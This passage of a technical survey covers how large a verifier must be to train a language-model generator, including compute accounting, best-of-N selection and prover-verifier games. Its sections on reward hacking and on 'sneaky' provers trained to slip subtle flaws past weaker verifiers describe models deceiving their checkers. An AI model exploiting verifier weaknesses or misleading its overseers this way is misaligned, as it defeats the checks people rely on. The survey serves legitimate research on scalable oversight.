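A larger verifier may train a better generator, but the compute it uses could instead go to more generator training. To compare these options, a developer first counts the arithmetic operations each requires, using only the models' sizes and the lengths of their inputs and outputs.

### Operations per answer

A language model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token. The extra 4N come from the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. These approximations go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025) gives a recent derivation. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number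 of parameters active for each token.

Take a 32B generator that writes 4,000-token answers, and ignore the prompts:

- sampling one answer: 2 × 32×10⁹ × 4,000 = 2.56×10¹⁴ operations
- updating the generator on it: 6 × 32×10⁹ × 4,000 = 7.68×10¹⁴ operations

The generator therefore costs about 1.02×10¹⁵ operations per answer. A verifier adds the following:

| Verifier | Work per answer | Operations | Added cost |
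|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B scalar, frozen | reads 4,000 tokens | 1.2×10¹³ | 1.2% |
| 1.5B scalar, trained on every answer | reads and trains on 4,000 | 4.8×10¹³ | 4.7% |
| 1.5B with written reasoning, frozen | reads 4,000, writes 16,000 | 6.0×10¹³ | 5.9% |
| 32B scalar, frozen | reads 4,000 | 2.56×10¹⁴ | 25% |
| 8B with written reasoning, frozen | reads 4,000, writes 16,000 | 3.2×10¹⁴ | 31% |
| 32B with written reasoning, frozen | reads 4,000, writes 16,000 | 1.28×10¹⁵ | 125% |

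The 8B verifier has a quarter of the parameters of the 32B scalar verifier, but it uses more compute because it processes five times as many tokens. The length of a verifier's reasoning can therefore matter more than its size, so a developer who wants to save compute should check whether the verifier needs 16,000 tokens of reasoning before trying a model smaller than 8B.

One formula covers every row. Let r be the size ratio in parameters, ℓ the length of the verdict divided by the length of the answer (0 for a scalar verifier), and f the share of answers on which the verifier also trains. The added cost is

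(r/4) · (1 + ℓ) · (1 + 3f)

A scalar verifier that trains on every answer adds exactly r to the generator's compute. If it trains on a tenth of the answers, it adds about r/3, or 1.5% for the 1.5B model. Co-training a small scalar verifier therefore takes little extra compute, but a verifier that reasons in writing can take a great deal, because GRPO compares several verdicts on the same answer. With eight verdicts for each answer and an update on all of them, the 8B verifier would use more than nine times as much compute as the generator, so a developer would have to train it on a small sample of the answers.

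A reference copy of the generator and a PPO critic may each use more compute than a small verifier. Penalizing the generator for drifting from the reference copy requires that copy to process every answer, which adds 25% to the generator's compute. A PPO critic as large as the generator processes and trains on every answer, which adds 100%. A later section gives measured savings from smaller critics.

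The 2N rule also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones, so it underestimates the compute needed for long verdicts. According to the derivation in *CWM*, attention adds about 2SdL operations per token in a forward pass, where S is the length of the text, d the model's internal width and L its number of layers. For a 32B model with 64 layers and a width of 5,120, attention adds 4% at 4,000 tokens. For an 8B verifier with 36 layers and a width of 4,096, it adds 37% at 20,000 tokens, which raises the verifier's added compute from 31% to about 41%.

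### Memory

Memory must be counted separately from operations, because it determines whether the models fit on the hardware. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual accounting for training with the Adam optimizer in mixed precision, which is 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients and 12 for the optimizer's data. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes per parameter for its weights.

Training the 32B generator takes 512 GB of memory, more than six 80 GB GPUs can hold, not counting space for intermediate results. A frozen 1.5B verifier takes 3 GB. Training it too takes 24 GB plus space for intermediate results, and *ZeRO* gives a model of this size as an example of one that a single 32 GB GPU could not train with standard software. A frozen 32B verifier takes 64 GB, and training it takes as much as training the generator. Mixture-of-experts verifiers save computation but not memory.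 A 30B model with 3B active parameters does the arithmetic of a 3B model but still occupies 60 GB.

### Slow writing and idle hardware

Sampling accounts for a quarter of the generator's operations but usually takes a much larger share of the time. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that it takes 60–80% of training time. Sampling is slow because the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every new token.

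Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured operations and running time for a pair similar to the one in the worked example. A 32B generator wrote 32 solutions to each competition maths problem, and a 1.5B scalar verifier scored them. Scoring used 2.0% as many operations as sampling but only 0.1% as much time (1.66 seconds against 1,434 on one H100 GPU). They also tested a 32B verifier that writes out its reasoning. One verdict per solution needed over 50% more operations than writing the solutions, and two verdicts per solution took 3,424 seconds.

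Using a smaller verifier speeds up writing less than proportionally. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the speed at which a model can write falls roughly with the square root of its size. An 8B verifier would then write about twice as fast as a 32B generator, despite being a quarter of the size. Its 16,000 tokens would take about twice as long as the generator's 4,000, although the verdict requires only 1.25 times as many operations as sampling.

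Many GPUs also sit idle during sampling. In the *BatchGen* runs, 16 GPUs began each step with 16 answers each, but the last few long answers took 30–80% of the sampling time, with at most one unfinished answer for every two GPUs. A verifier adds a second source of idle time. If the two models take turns on the same GPUs, some GPUs sit idle while each model finishes its longest outputs. If each model has its own GPUs, one set may sit idle while the other works.

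*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of a verifier leaving its GPUs idle. To train an 8B software agent, the team reserved 4 of 32 GPUs for a frozen 7B judge, which used an average of 7.4% of their capacity, or less than 1% of the capacity of all 32. Moving the judge to a pool of GPUs shared with other jobs raised utilisation to 88% and halved the sampling time. This was possible because the judge was frozen, so any copy of it could be used. With a co-trained verifier, the pool would need new weights after every update.

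A verifier that writes long verdicts can need as much hardware as the generator's sampling. In *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained generators of 1.5B to 72B parameters with frozen judges that could write up to 20,000 tokens on answers of up to 15,000 tokens. When they gave each task its own GPUs and tuned the split, they ended up with as many GPUs for judging as for sampling in all four pairs of models, even the one with a 32B generator and a judge with only 3B active parameters. Their own system moves GPUs between sampling, judging and updating as the queues change. It processed 1.5 to 1.95 times as many tokens per second as the fixed split, and reached the same accuracy in about 30 hours instead of more than 50. Better scheduling may save more GPU time than a smaller verifier would.

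### Generator training wasted on a poor signal

The largest hidden cost of a cheap verifier may be the generator's own training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cheap verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76–82% of verdicts. The expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. On an independent medical benchmark, the generator trained with the cheap verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the expensive verifier, it was still improving at the last checkpoint. More than half of the cheap run was worse than useless. (OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so this is a comparison of quality and price, not of parameters.)

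In the worked budget, the same total compute covers about 24% more training answers with the frozen 1.5B scalar verifier than with the 32B one. If more than about 19% of the run with the small verifier comes after the generator's true quality has peaked, the larger verifier would have given more useful training. This assumes that the generator learns equally much from a useful answer with either verifier, an assumption that favours the small one if its signal is noisier.

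Stopping at the peak avoids wasting compute on further training, though the generator then stays at that level. Finding the peak takes little compute. If each step uses 2,048 answers, sampling another 1,000 every 20 steps for the reference evaluator adds 0.6% to the generator's compute, plus the compute needed to run the evaluator.

### Picking answers at use time

Developers face the same choice after training, when the generator writes several answers to a user's problem and the verifier picks one. Cobbe and colleagues made their early size comparison in this setting, and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. Both pairings used the same amount of compute, because a model with N parameters takes 2N operations per token whether it is writing or reading. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used models with 6B and 175B parameters, and found that adding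 a verifier improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. But with 100 solutions per problem, a 6B generator and a 6B verifier together need about seven times as many operations as a single answer from a 175B model.

These results are from 2021, with scalar verifiers and grade-school problems. Written verification raises a different question, because its price competes directly with that of more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared it with *majority voting*, which picks the most common final answer and needs no verifier. They used Llama-3.1-8B both to solve competition problems and, after fine-tuning, to verify the solutions. With S solutions, V verdicts on each, and verdicts λ times as long as solutions, the cost in units of one solution is

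C = S(1 + λV)

In their set-up λ was 2, so 16 solutions with 32 verdicts each cost as much as 1,040 solutions without any.

Verification matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed 8 times as much compute to do so, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Verification helped more on hard problems. On a harder competition, it almost doubled voting's success rate, but used 256 times the compute. When verification was used with a compute budget C, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution grew as C^0.39. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore do best with about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

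Because one model did both jobs, the experiment does not show what happens with a small verifier. Montgomery and colleagues supply that case. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems have short numerical answers, their 32B generator and 1.5B scalar verifier gave these results with 32 solutions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 51.9% |
| Highest verifier score | 60.8% |
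| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Vote weighted by verifier scores | 68.8% |

The small verifier was worse than voting when used alone, but adding it to the vote improved results for almost no extra compute. Combining the two beat the 32B written verifier by up to 15.3 points for budgets under about 22 minutes per problem, but the written verifier did better with larger budgets. Voting only works when answers are short enough to match, so for essays, proofs and most code a developer has to rely on the verifier or on tests.

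Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, explains why the best choice changes with the budget. Suppose a share c of the generator's answers to a problem is correct, and the system submits a random answer from those that the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. With a = TPR·c and s = a + FPR·(1 − c), the chance of submitting a correct answer after N samples is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

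For the verifier in the first section's table, with c = 0.4, a is 0.36 and s is 0.45. The success rate is 36% with one sample, 73% with four and almost 80% with ten. It never exceeds 80%, because a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong. Once success nears this limit, only a better verifier helps. Reducing the false-positive rate from 15% to 5%, for example, would raise the limit to 92%. With a single sample, the verifier lowers success from 40% to 36%, because it rejects some correct answers and there is no second attempt. Iyengar found the same with a software agent, whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a verifier filtered its only attempt.

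Collecting more verdicts on each answer does not always improve verification. Iyengar compared a majority vote over nine calls to language-model judges with a single call. With 64 samples, the vote raised success by 4.8 points on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). It changed almost nothing on the MATH-500 problems because the judges made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Across seven benchmarks, every fixed rule for splitting the budget fell at least 2.5 points short of the best split on at least one benchmark. This includes an adaptation of the rule by Singhi and colleagues, which Iyengar applied well outside its original setting. A plan fitted to a small labelled sample stayed within 0.8 points of the best split, but it needs a new sample whenever the generator changes, because the verifier's error rate can change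 too. For example, the basic tests of a coding benchmark accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by a weak model and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

A smaller verifier saves little when the generator accounts for most of the cost. In *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a verifier checks each booking or cancellation by a customer-service agent before it takes effect. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the verifier raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials from 46% to 58%. Using GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier cut the cost of a trial by about 13%, but the share rose only to 52%, half the gain. The two verifiers differed by three of the 50 tasks. Systems can also combine cheap and expensive checks. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies systems that rank candidates with a cheap score, then decide at each step whether to run a reliable but expensive check on the best one or generate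 more.

### Why good picking does not make a verifier safe to train against

A verifier that picks among N answers can make any answer at most N times as likely as it was from the generator alone. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that always earns the top score. With 100 samples, the system submits the trick at most 1% of the time, so a test that picks from 100 samples would barely detect it. Training has no such limit, because each update builds on the last. In the simplified calculation from the section on theory, a trick this rare at the start would overtake the correct answers after about 79 rounds.

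*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports such a failure with a fine-tuned 1.5B maths verifier. The verifier did well on a fixed set of answers, but during reinforcement learning its rewards drifted away from those of GPT-4o, the reference evaluator. The generator's test accuracy then fell, and training collapsed. Training stayed stable with an untrained 1.5B verifier and with a rule-based checker.

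The direction of a verifier's errors also matters more in training than at use time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks whose exact reward a program can compute, and trains on deliberately damaged versions of that reward. In every repeated run, training on a version that erred towards acceptance led to a lower true reward than training on the exact version. At use time, a lenient verifier lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct but does not change the generator.

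A verifier can also be worse at picking the best of several answers than at training a generator. Picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by chance, so even random errors make the picks worse, and the problem grows with more samples. In training, random errors partly cancel out, as in the earlier runs with flipped rewards. A developer who rejects a small verifier because it picks worse answers than majority voting may therefore be rejecting one that would have trained the generator well.

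## Training a small verifier against a large prover

A frozen verifier keeps its weaknesses throughout training, so a generator that finds one can keep exploiting it. A *prover-verifier game* is meant to remove these weaknesses by training the two models against each other. The generator, or prover, is trained to find wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the verifier is then trained to reject them. The main experiment with language models compared verifiers whose pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount, so it is the best available evidence on how small a co-trained verifier can be. Its purpose, however, was to make a strong model write solutions that a weaker model, and ultimately a person, can check, rather than to save compute.

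### Why the verifier moves first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover reads the question and sends the verifier one message. The verifier then estimates how likely it is that the answer is yes. Each model minimises its own loss:

- verifier: −log(probability that the verifier gives to the correct answer)
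- prover: −log(probability that the verifier gives to "yes")

The prover always argues for yes, so it helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and misleads it when the correct answer is no. Ideally, the trained verifier is complete and sound, as in an interactive proof. It is complete if the right prover can convince it whenever the correct answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is no.

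Whether the game leads to this outcome depends on which model commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can tailor its rule to that prover, and any difference between the messages for yes-questions and no-questions helps the verifier say no. The prover therefore does best by sending messages from which the verifier can learn nothing.

Now suppose the verifier commits to a rule first, before it sees the question. If the rule accepts only valid proofs, the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists. The verifier then makes no errors, so it can't do better with a rule that a prover could fool. Anil and colleagues proved that if a complete and sound rule is available, the equilibria of this verifier-first game are exactly the complete and sound ones. If both models commit at the same time, those are still equilibria, but so is one in which the verifier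 ignores the prover.

The proof needs restrictive assumptions about both players, and Hammond and Adam-Day found a counterexample to the result when those assumptions are dropped (see the section on theory). No one can compute such an equilibrium for large neural networks. In practice, Anil and colleagues updated the two models in turns, then tested the verifier by freezing it and either training the prover further against it or optimising the messages directly.

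In one of their tasks, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image, but it could see only part of the image, and the prover could tell it where to look. After training in the game, the verifier's precision was 1.00 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer, had a precision of 0 in both tests because it had learned to accept the message without checking it.

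### One round, step by step

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to grade-school maths problems with known numerical answers. They used the problems Cobbe and colleagues had introduced and about 100,000 synthetic ones. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had been lightly fine-tuned on maths texts, including human-written proofs. The prover now writes a full solution with a final answer, and the verifier scores it.

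The prover uses the same weights for two roles, and its prompt determines which one it plays. In the *helpful* role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, its instructions are to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point the flaw out.

Completeness here means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same model family. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for approximate versions of both.

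1. Split the training problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover, so that the two models never train on the same problem.
2. Collect solutions to the verifier's problems from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each. Train the verifier on them, beginning from its original weights.
3. Freeze the verifier. Train the prover against it with PPO, also beginning from its original weights, and choose the role at random for each problem.
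4. End the round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones.
5. Add solutions from the new prover to the mixture and return to step 2. Stop altogether when the sneaky prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

Step 3 trains the prover against a fixed verifier, so the prover has time to find its best response before the verifier changes. This imitates the verifier-first order. In some experiments, including the attack tests below, each round instead lasted a fixed number of steps.

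The mixture keeps solutions from earlier provers because a verifier trained only on the newest tricks might forget the older ones. The number of solutions per problem stays the same in every round, so later verifiers train on more varied errors but not on more data.

Restarting both models makes the rounds easier to compare. If the helpful prover is better in round 5 than in round 1, the change must come from the verifier. The effect may be indirect, though, because when the sneaky prover takes longer to fool the verifier, the round lasts longer and the helpful prover gets more training.

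The restarts also use a lot of compute, because every round trains the large prover again. Retraining a verifier that uses a thousandth of the prover's compute adds almost nothing. With five rounds of equal length and half the samples in the sneaky role, only a tenth of the prover's samples would train the final model to be helpful.

### How the verifier and the prover learn

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. Its loss is

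−log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)) + λV²

where V is the verifier's score and λ is a small constant. The first term is the comparison loss of an ordinary reward model, with known answers in place of human preferences. If the correct solution scores 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4, the first term is 0.37. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.17. The λ term keeps the scores near zero, because the first term depends only on the difference between them.

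The prover's reward depends on both the verifier's score and the known answer. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the trainer subtracts the batch's average score from each score. A solution with a below-average score gets a reward of −1. For any other solution, the size of the reward is the difference from the average, and its sign is positive if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and negative if it does not. Here is a constructed batch with an average score of 0.5, with the rewards it would earn in each role:

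| Solution | Score | Difference from average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Because each solution is checked against a known answer, the helpful prover never earns a positive reward for a wrong one, even if the verifier gives it a high score. The verifier's false positives therefore can't train the prover to write convincing wrong solutions, as they can in ordinary generator training. The verifier can still harm training by giving low scores to correct solutions that are too hard for it to check.

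In the table, the helpful prover gets a lower reward for the unconvincing correct solution (−1) than for the moderately convincing wrong one (−0.5). This departs from the theory, which requires every solution that fits the role to get a higher reward than any that does not. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better in practice.

They also tried a reward closer to the theory, in which a solution that fits the prover's role earns the verifier's score and any other solution gets −2. With this reward, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed fell between rounds 1 and 3.

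They attribute this to the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developing different styles. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier can do well in training by recognising the style without checking any maths. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution. With the reward in the table, it was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. With the alternative reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart. A developer can repeat this test after each round with little compute. If a tiny classifier can identify the role, the verifier may be learning to recognise style instead of checking the maths.

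The game requires known answers, and a developer who has them would get higher accuracy by training the prover on them directly. Training against the verifier pushes the prover to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues hope this habit will carry over to problems without known answers, but they did not test it.

### How small the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues give model sizes as pretraining compute relative to the prover's, and do not publish parameter counts. The second column below converts these ratios to parameters, assuming that the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

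| Verifier's compute relative to the prover | Possible ratio in parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 1/100 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 (10⁻³) | 1/32 | Game works, but attacks succeed until round 4 |
| 1/100 (10⁻²) | 1/10 | Game works, and no attack succeeds after round 0 |
| about 1/63 (10⁻¹·⁸) | 1/8 | Accuracy develops much as at 1/1,000 |
| 1 (10⁰) | 1 | Strong prover, poor legibility, verifier does not become more robust |

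Between 1/1,000 and 1/63, the verifier's size had little effect on how the helpful and sneaky provers' accuracy changed over the rounds, but it clearly affected how well the verifier resisted attack. To measure this resistance, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to fool a finished verifier. Some used one of the two sneaky rewards described above, and others maximised the verifier's score. With the sneaky rewards, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and they scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker that maximised the score succeeded once its accuracy fell below 20%.

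Attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. At 1/100, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against any verifier after round 0. At 1/1,000, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. The helpful prover's accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer the larger verifier.

These attacks test the verifier more strictly than measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of solutions, because the attacker can search for the verifier's mistakes. They are still far from proving that the verifier is sound. All three kinds of attack used reinforcement learning, and a longer run or an attacker with access to the verifier's weights might have found errors they missed.

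When the verifier was 1/10,000 the size of the prover, the prover's text became incoherent. Asked for the age of a girl's father, the prover wrote several sentences about introducing "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", then concluded that he "paid a total of 385 dollars". Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this limited may be fundamentally unable to check the solutions. If so, training on its scores would reward something other than sound reasoning.

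The failure at equal size is more surprising, because below that size, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The paper suggests that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, which would explain why the verifier did not become more robust. Legibility may have been poor simply because a verifier as capable as the prover can follow obscure solutions, and so puts less pressure on the prover to write clearly.

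These results don't show that the game must fail outside the range of sizes that worked. The main setting that Kirchner and colleagues tuned was the mix of old provers' solutions in the verifier's training data. They tuned it with a verifier at 1/1,000 of the prover's compute and reused it at the other sizes, and they say that poor settings may explain the failures at both extremes. The results do support starting with a verifier at about 1/100 of the prover's compute.

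### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the prover, and the study collected 15,983 judgements. The study left out problems for which a prover's samples were all correct or all wrong, so it provides little evidence about problems that the prover always solves.

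The comparison prover, trained only to reach the known answer, became very accurate. But its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

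The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds of the game went on. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to check as those of the untrained prover, and many more of them were correct. Nobody had rewarded the prover for being clear to people, so some of what makes a solution easy for a small model to check must also help a hurried reader.

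The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot study with a design flaw. Ten contractors judged solutions over about a month, starting with those from the early rounds. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell in later rounds, which could mean that the errors had become subtler or that the contractors were tired, though practice would have raised their accuracy. A separate check supports the explanation that the errors had become subtler. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds while the worst portion of each solution stayed clearly wrong, so the errors had become fewer and more local.

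The human judgements for the equal-size verifier came from the same pilot. There is therefore less evidence that its prover's output was hard for people to check than that small verifiers improved legibility.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone, a loss called the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game raised accuracy by about half as much as training on the known answers did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone.

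The lower accuracy of the prover trained with a small verifier doesn't establish a verifier ceiling, meaning that a better verifier would have improved the prover further, because the comparison above replaces the verifier with known answers and also drops the requirement that solutions be legible. Comparing verifier sizes is more relevant. Increasing the verifier's compute 16-fold, from 1/1,000 to 1/63 of the prover's, left the accuracy curves largely unchanged, which is evidence against a ceiling in that range. Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced a strong prover, but its solutions were hard to check, so this setup may have avoided the loss of accuracy because it no longer enforced legibility.

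Other features of the set-up could account for much of the loss. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover, which is learning to get answers wrong. The reward can also penalize a correct solution more than a wrong one, as in the table above. And the prover has to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so it cannot abandon an approach and start again without making the solution harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think their figure may overstate the tax, and suggest that one model could find the answer and another explain it.

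The prover trained with the 1/10,000 verifier is more likely to have been limited by its verifier. It was weak, and a larger verifier in the same game led to a stronger prover. But different settings might have removed the difference.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried that division of labour in a *decoupled* prover-verifier game. They first trained a *solver* on known answers alone, then froze it. A *translator* read the problem and the solver's rough work, and rewrote the work as a solution that a small verifier can check.

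The translator also has two roles. In the *faithful* role, it must keep the solver's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the *sneaky* role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know what to avoid. Kim and Lee proved that if the players are ideal and the verifier moves first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and its solutions are checkable.

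They used Llama-2-7B as both solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, a size ratio of about 1 to 5 in parameters. The problems were again grade-school maths, 8,000 for the verifier and 8,000 for the other two models. As in the earlier game, the verifier and translator restarted from their original weights in each of eight rounds. Each round counted twice as much as the one before in the verifier's training mixture, so the newest translations always made up more than half of it. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

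| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on known answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems, so its accuracy could hardly have differed from the solver's. A comparison with the ordinary game, where accuracy fell by 35 points, is more informative. But Kim and Lee also departed from the earlier experiment by changing the verifier's loss function and the training algorithm, giving the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopping in round 4 because that prover could no longer fool the verifier. They also note that their single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the gap.

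Keeping the accuracy is useful only if the translations are easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They rely on sample outputs, which they describe as shorter and more structured in later rounds. One sample shows why shorter may not mean easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translator's first version includes both 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Its version from round 8 leaves out the addition but still gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's version from the same round shows the same working but gives the answer as 126. The two round 8 solutions differ only in the final number, so the reader has to supply the missing addition to tell which is right.

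The translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. Kim and Lee meant to discourage it from making these convincing. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses reward in proportion to its normalised score, which cannot exceed about 1.7 with four translations per problem. A translation that scores below average always gets −2, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer still earns more than an unconvincing one. Such a system should show the verifier's verdict along with the translation, because clear writing is not evidence that the answer is correct.

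They report only a preliminary trial of a smaller verifier, with 0.5B parameters, which improved legibility less. The translator was 14 times its size, perhaps a smaller gap than the one that worked for Kirchner and colleagues. If the result holds up, it would suggest that the verifier needs a minimum level of skill, so a size ratio that works for one pair of models may fail for a weaker pair.

In the decoupled game, a small verifier can no longer lower the share of correct answers, but it may still limit the share for which the translator can write a solution the verifier can check. Measuring that limit would require the verifier's acceptance rate on correct translations and its resistance to new attacks at several verifier sizes, neither of which Kim and Lee report.

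### Beyond grade-school mathematics

Grade-school problems are short and have standard solutions, so a small model can check most steps. Hammond and Adam-Day ran the closest test on a harder task, checking code. They took human-written solutions to programming problems, had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into half of them, and discarded any altered program that still passed every test. The typical bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier that had to decide whether each program was correct. In each of eight rounds, both models restarted training on all the exchanges so far.

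Every form of the game gave a modest improvement over a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came when the verifier could question one or two provers over several turns. Most forms also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten of its attempts, a measure closer to soundness than average accuracy is. The experiment shows that a small verifier can judge code somewhat better with a stronger model's help. But the prover argued about programs it had not written, so the experiment does not test whether the game trains a model to write better or clearer code.

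Hammond and Adam-Day varied the verifier's size on a toy task, deciding whether two small graphs have the same structure. Only the larger verifiers solved it. Compared with a prover that sent random messages, a trained prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but could learn to use the answers to its questions. Weaker verifiers gained little from it. A single message from the prover did not improve results on this task, because the simple checking method requires the verifier to ask about a vertex it chooses. For some tasks, letting the verifier ask questions may help more than making it larger.

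When someone can write the checking procedure by hand, the verifier needs no training. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) describes a small GPT model that calculates greatest common divisors and has to prove each result to a simple fixed program. With ordinary training, the model gave the right divisor for almost all inputs but couldn't prove it. After training on example exchanges with the program, it proved its answer 60.3% of the time, and annotating the examples raised this to 96.7%. Most tasks for which developers want a learned verifier have no such program.

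Verifiers that are not trained for the game give mixed results on harder questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had one language model, the verifier, question another about its answers to graduate-level science questions and to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. Answers that the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

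The loss of legibility that the game was meant to prevent also appears in newer models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave weak models, with 1B and 3.8B parameters, longer and longer portions of the reasoning and recorded how often they reached the correct answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weak models less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

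In maths and logic, reasoning that helped weak models reach the answer also tended to be easier for them to verify. The link was weaker for questions that depend on facts, which a small verifier may not know.

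## Other procedures for training both models together

Prover-verifier games restart both models in every round. Other procedures keep the same two models throughout one run and update them in turns or at the same time. They usually aim for higher accuracy on problems with known answers. Very few of these experiments varied the size of the smaller model. The most systematic comparison varied the size of a critic, which predicts the reward of a partly written answer.

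### How small a critic can be

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, a single 1.7B critic could guide an 8B generator, about five times its size, but could not reliably guide a 14B one, about eight times its size. A 4B critic could guide the 14B generator, and so could two 1.7B critics trained on separate shares of the answers. The limit for the single 1.7B critic is probably the clearest size threshold in the literature on joint training, but the 14B runs used deliberately hard problems, which may have contributed to the failure.

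Each critic learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions:

loss = average of (V(sₜ) − Rₜ)²

Here sₜ is the problem plus the answer up to token *t*, V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction, and Rₜ is the reward that the answer went on to receive. The trainer averages the predictions of the two critics into V̄(sₜ) and uses the average to calculate the advantage of each token. With the settings for the 4B and 8B generators, the usual PPO formula reduces to

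Aₜ = R − V̄(sₜ)

where R is the reward for the finished answer.

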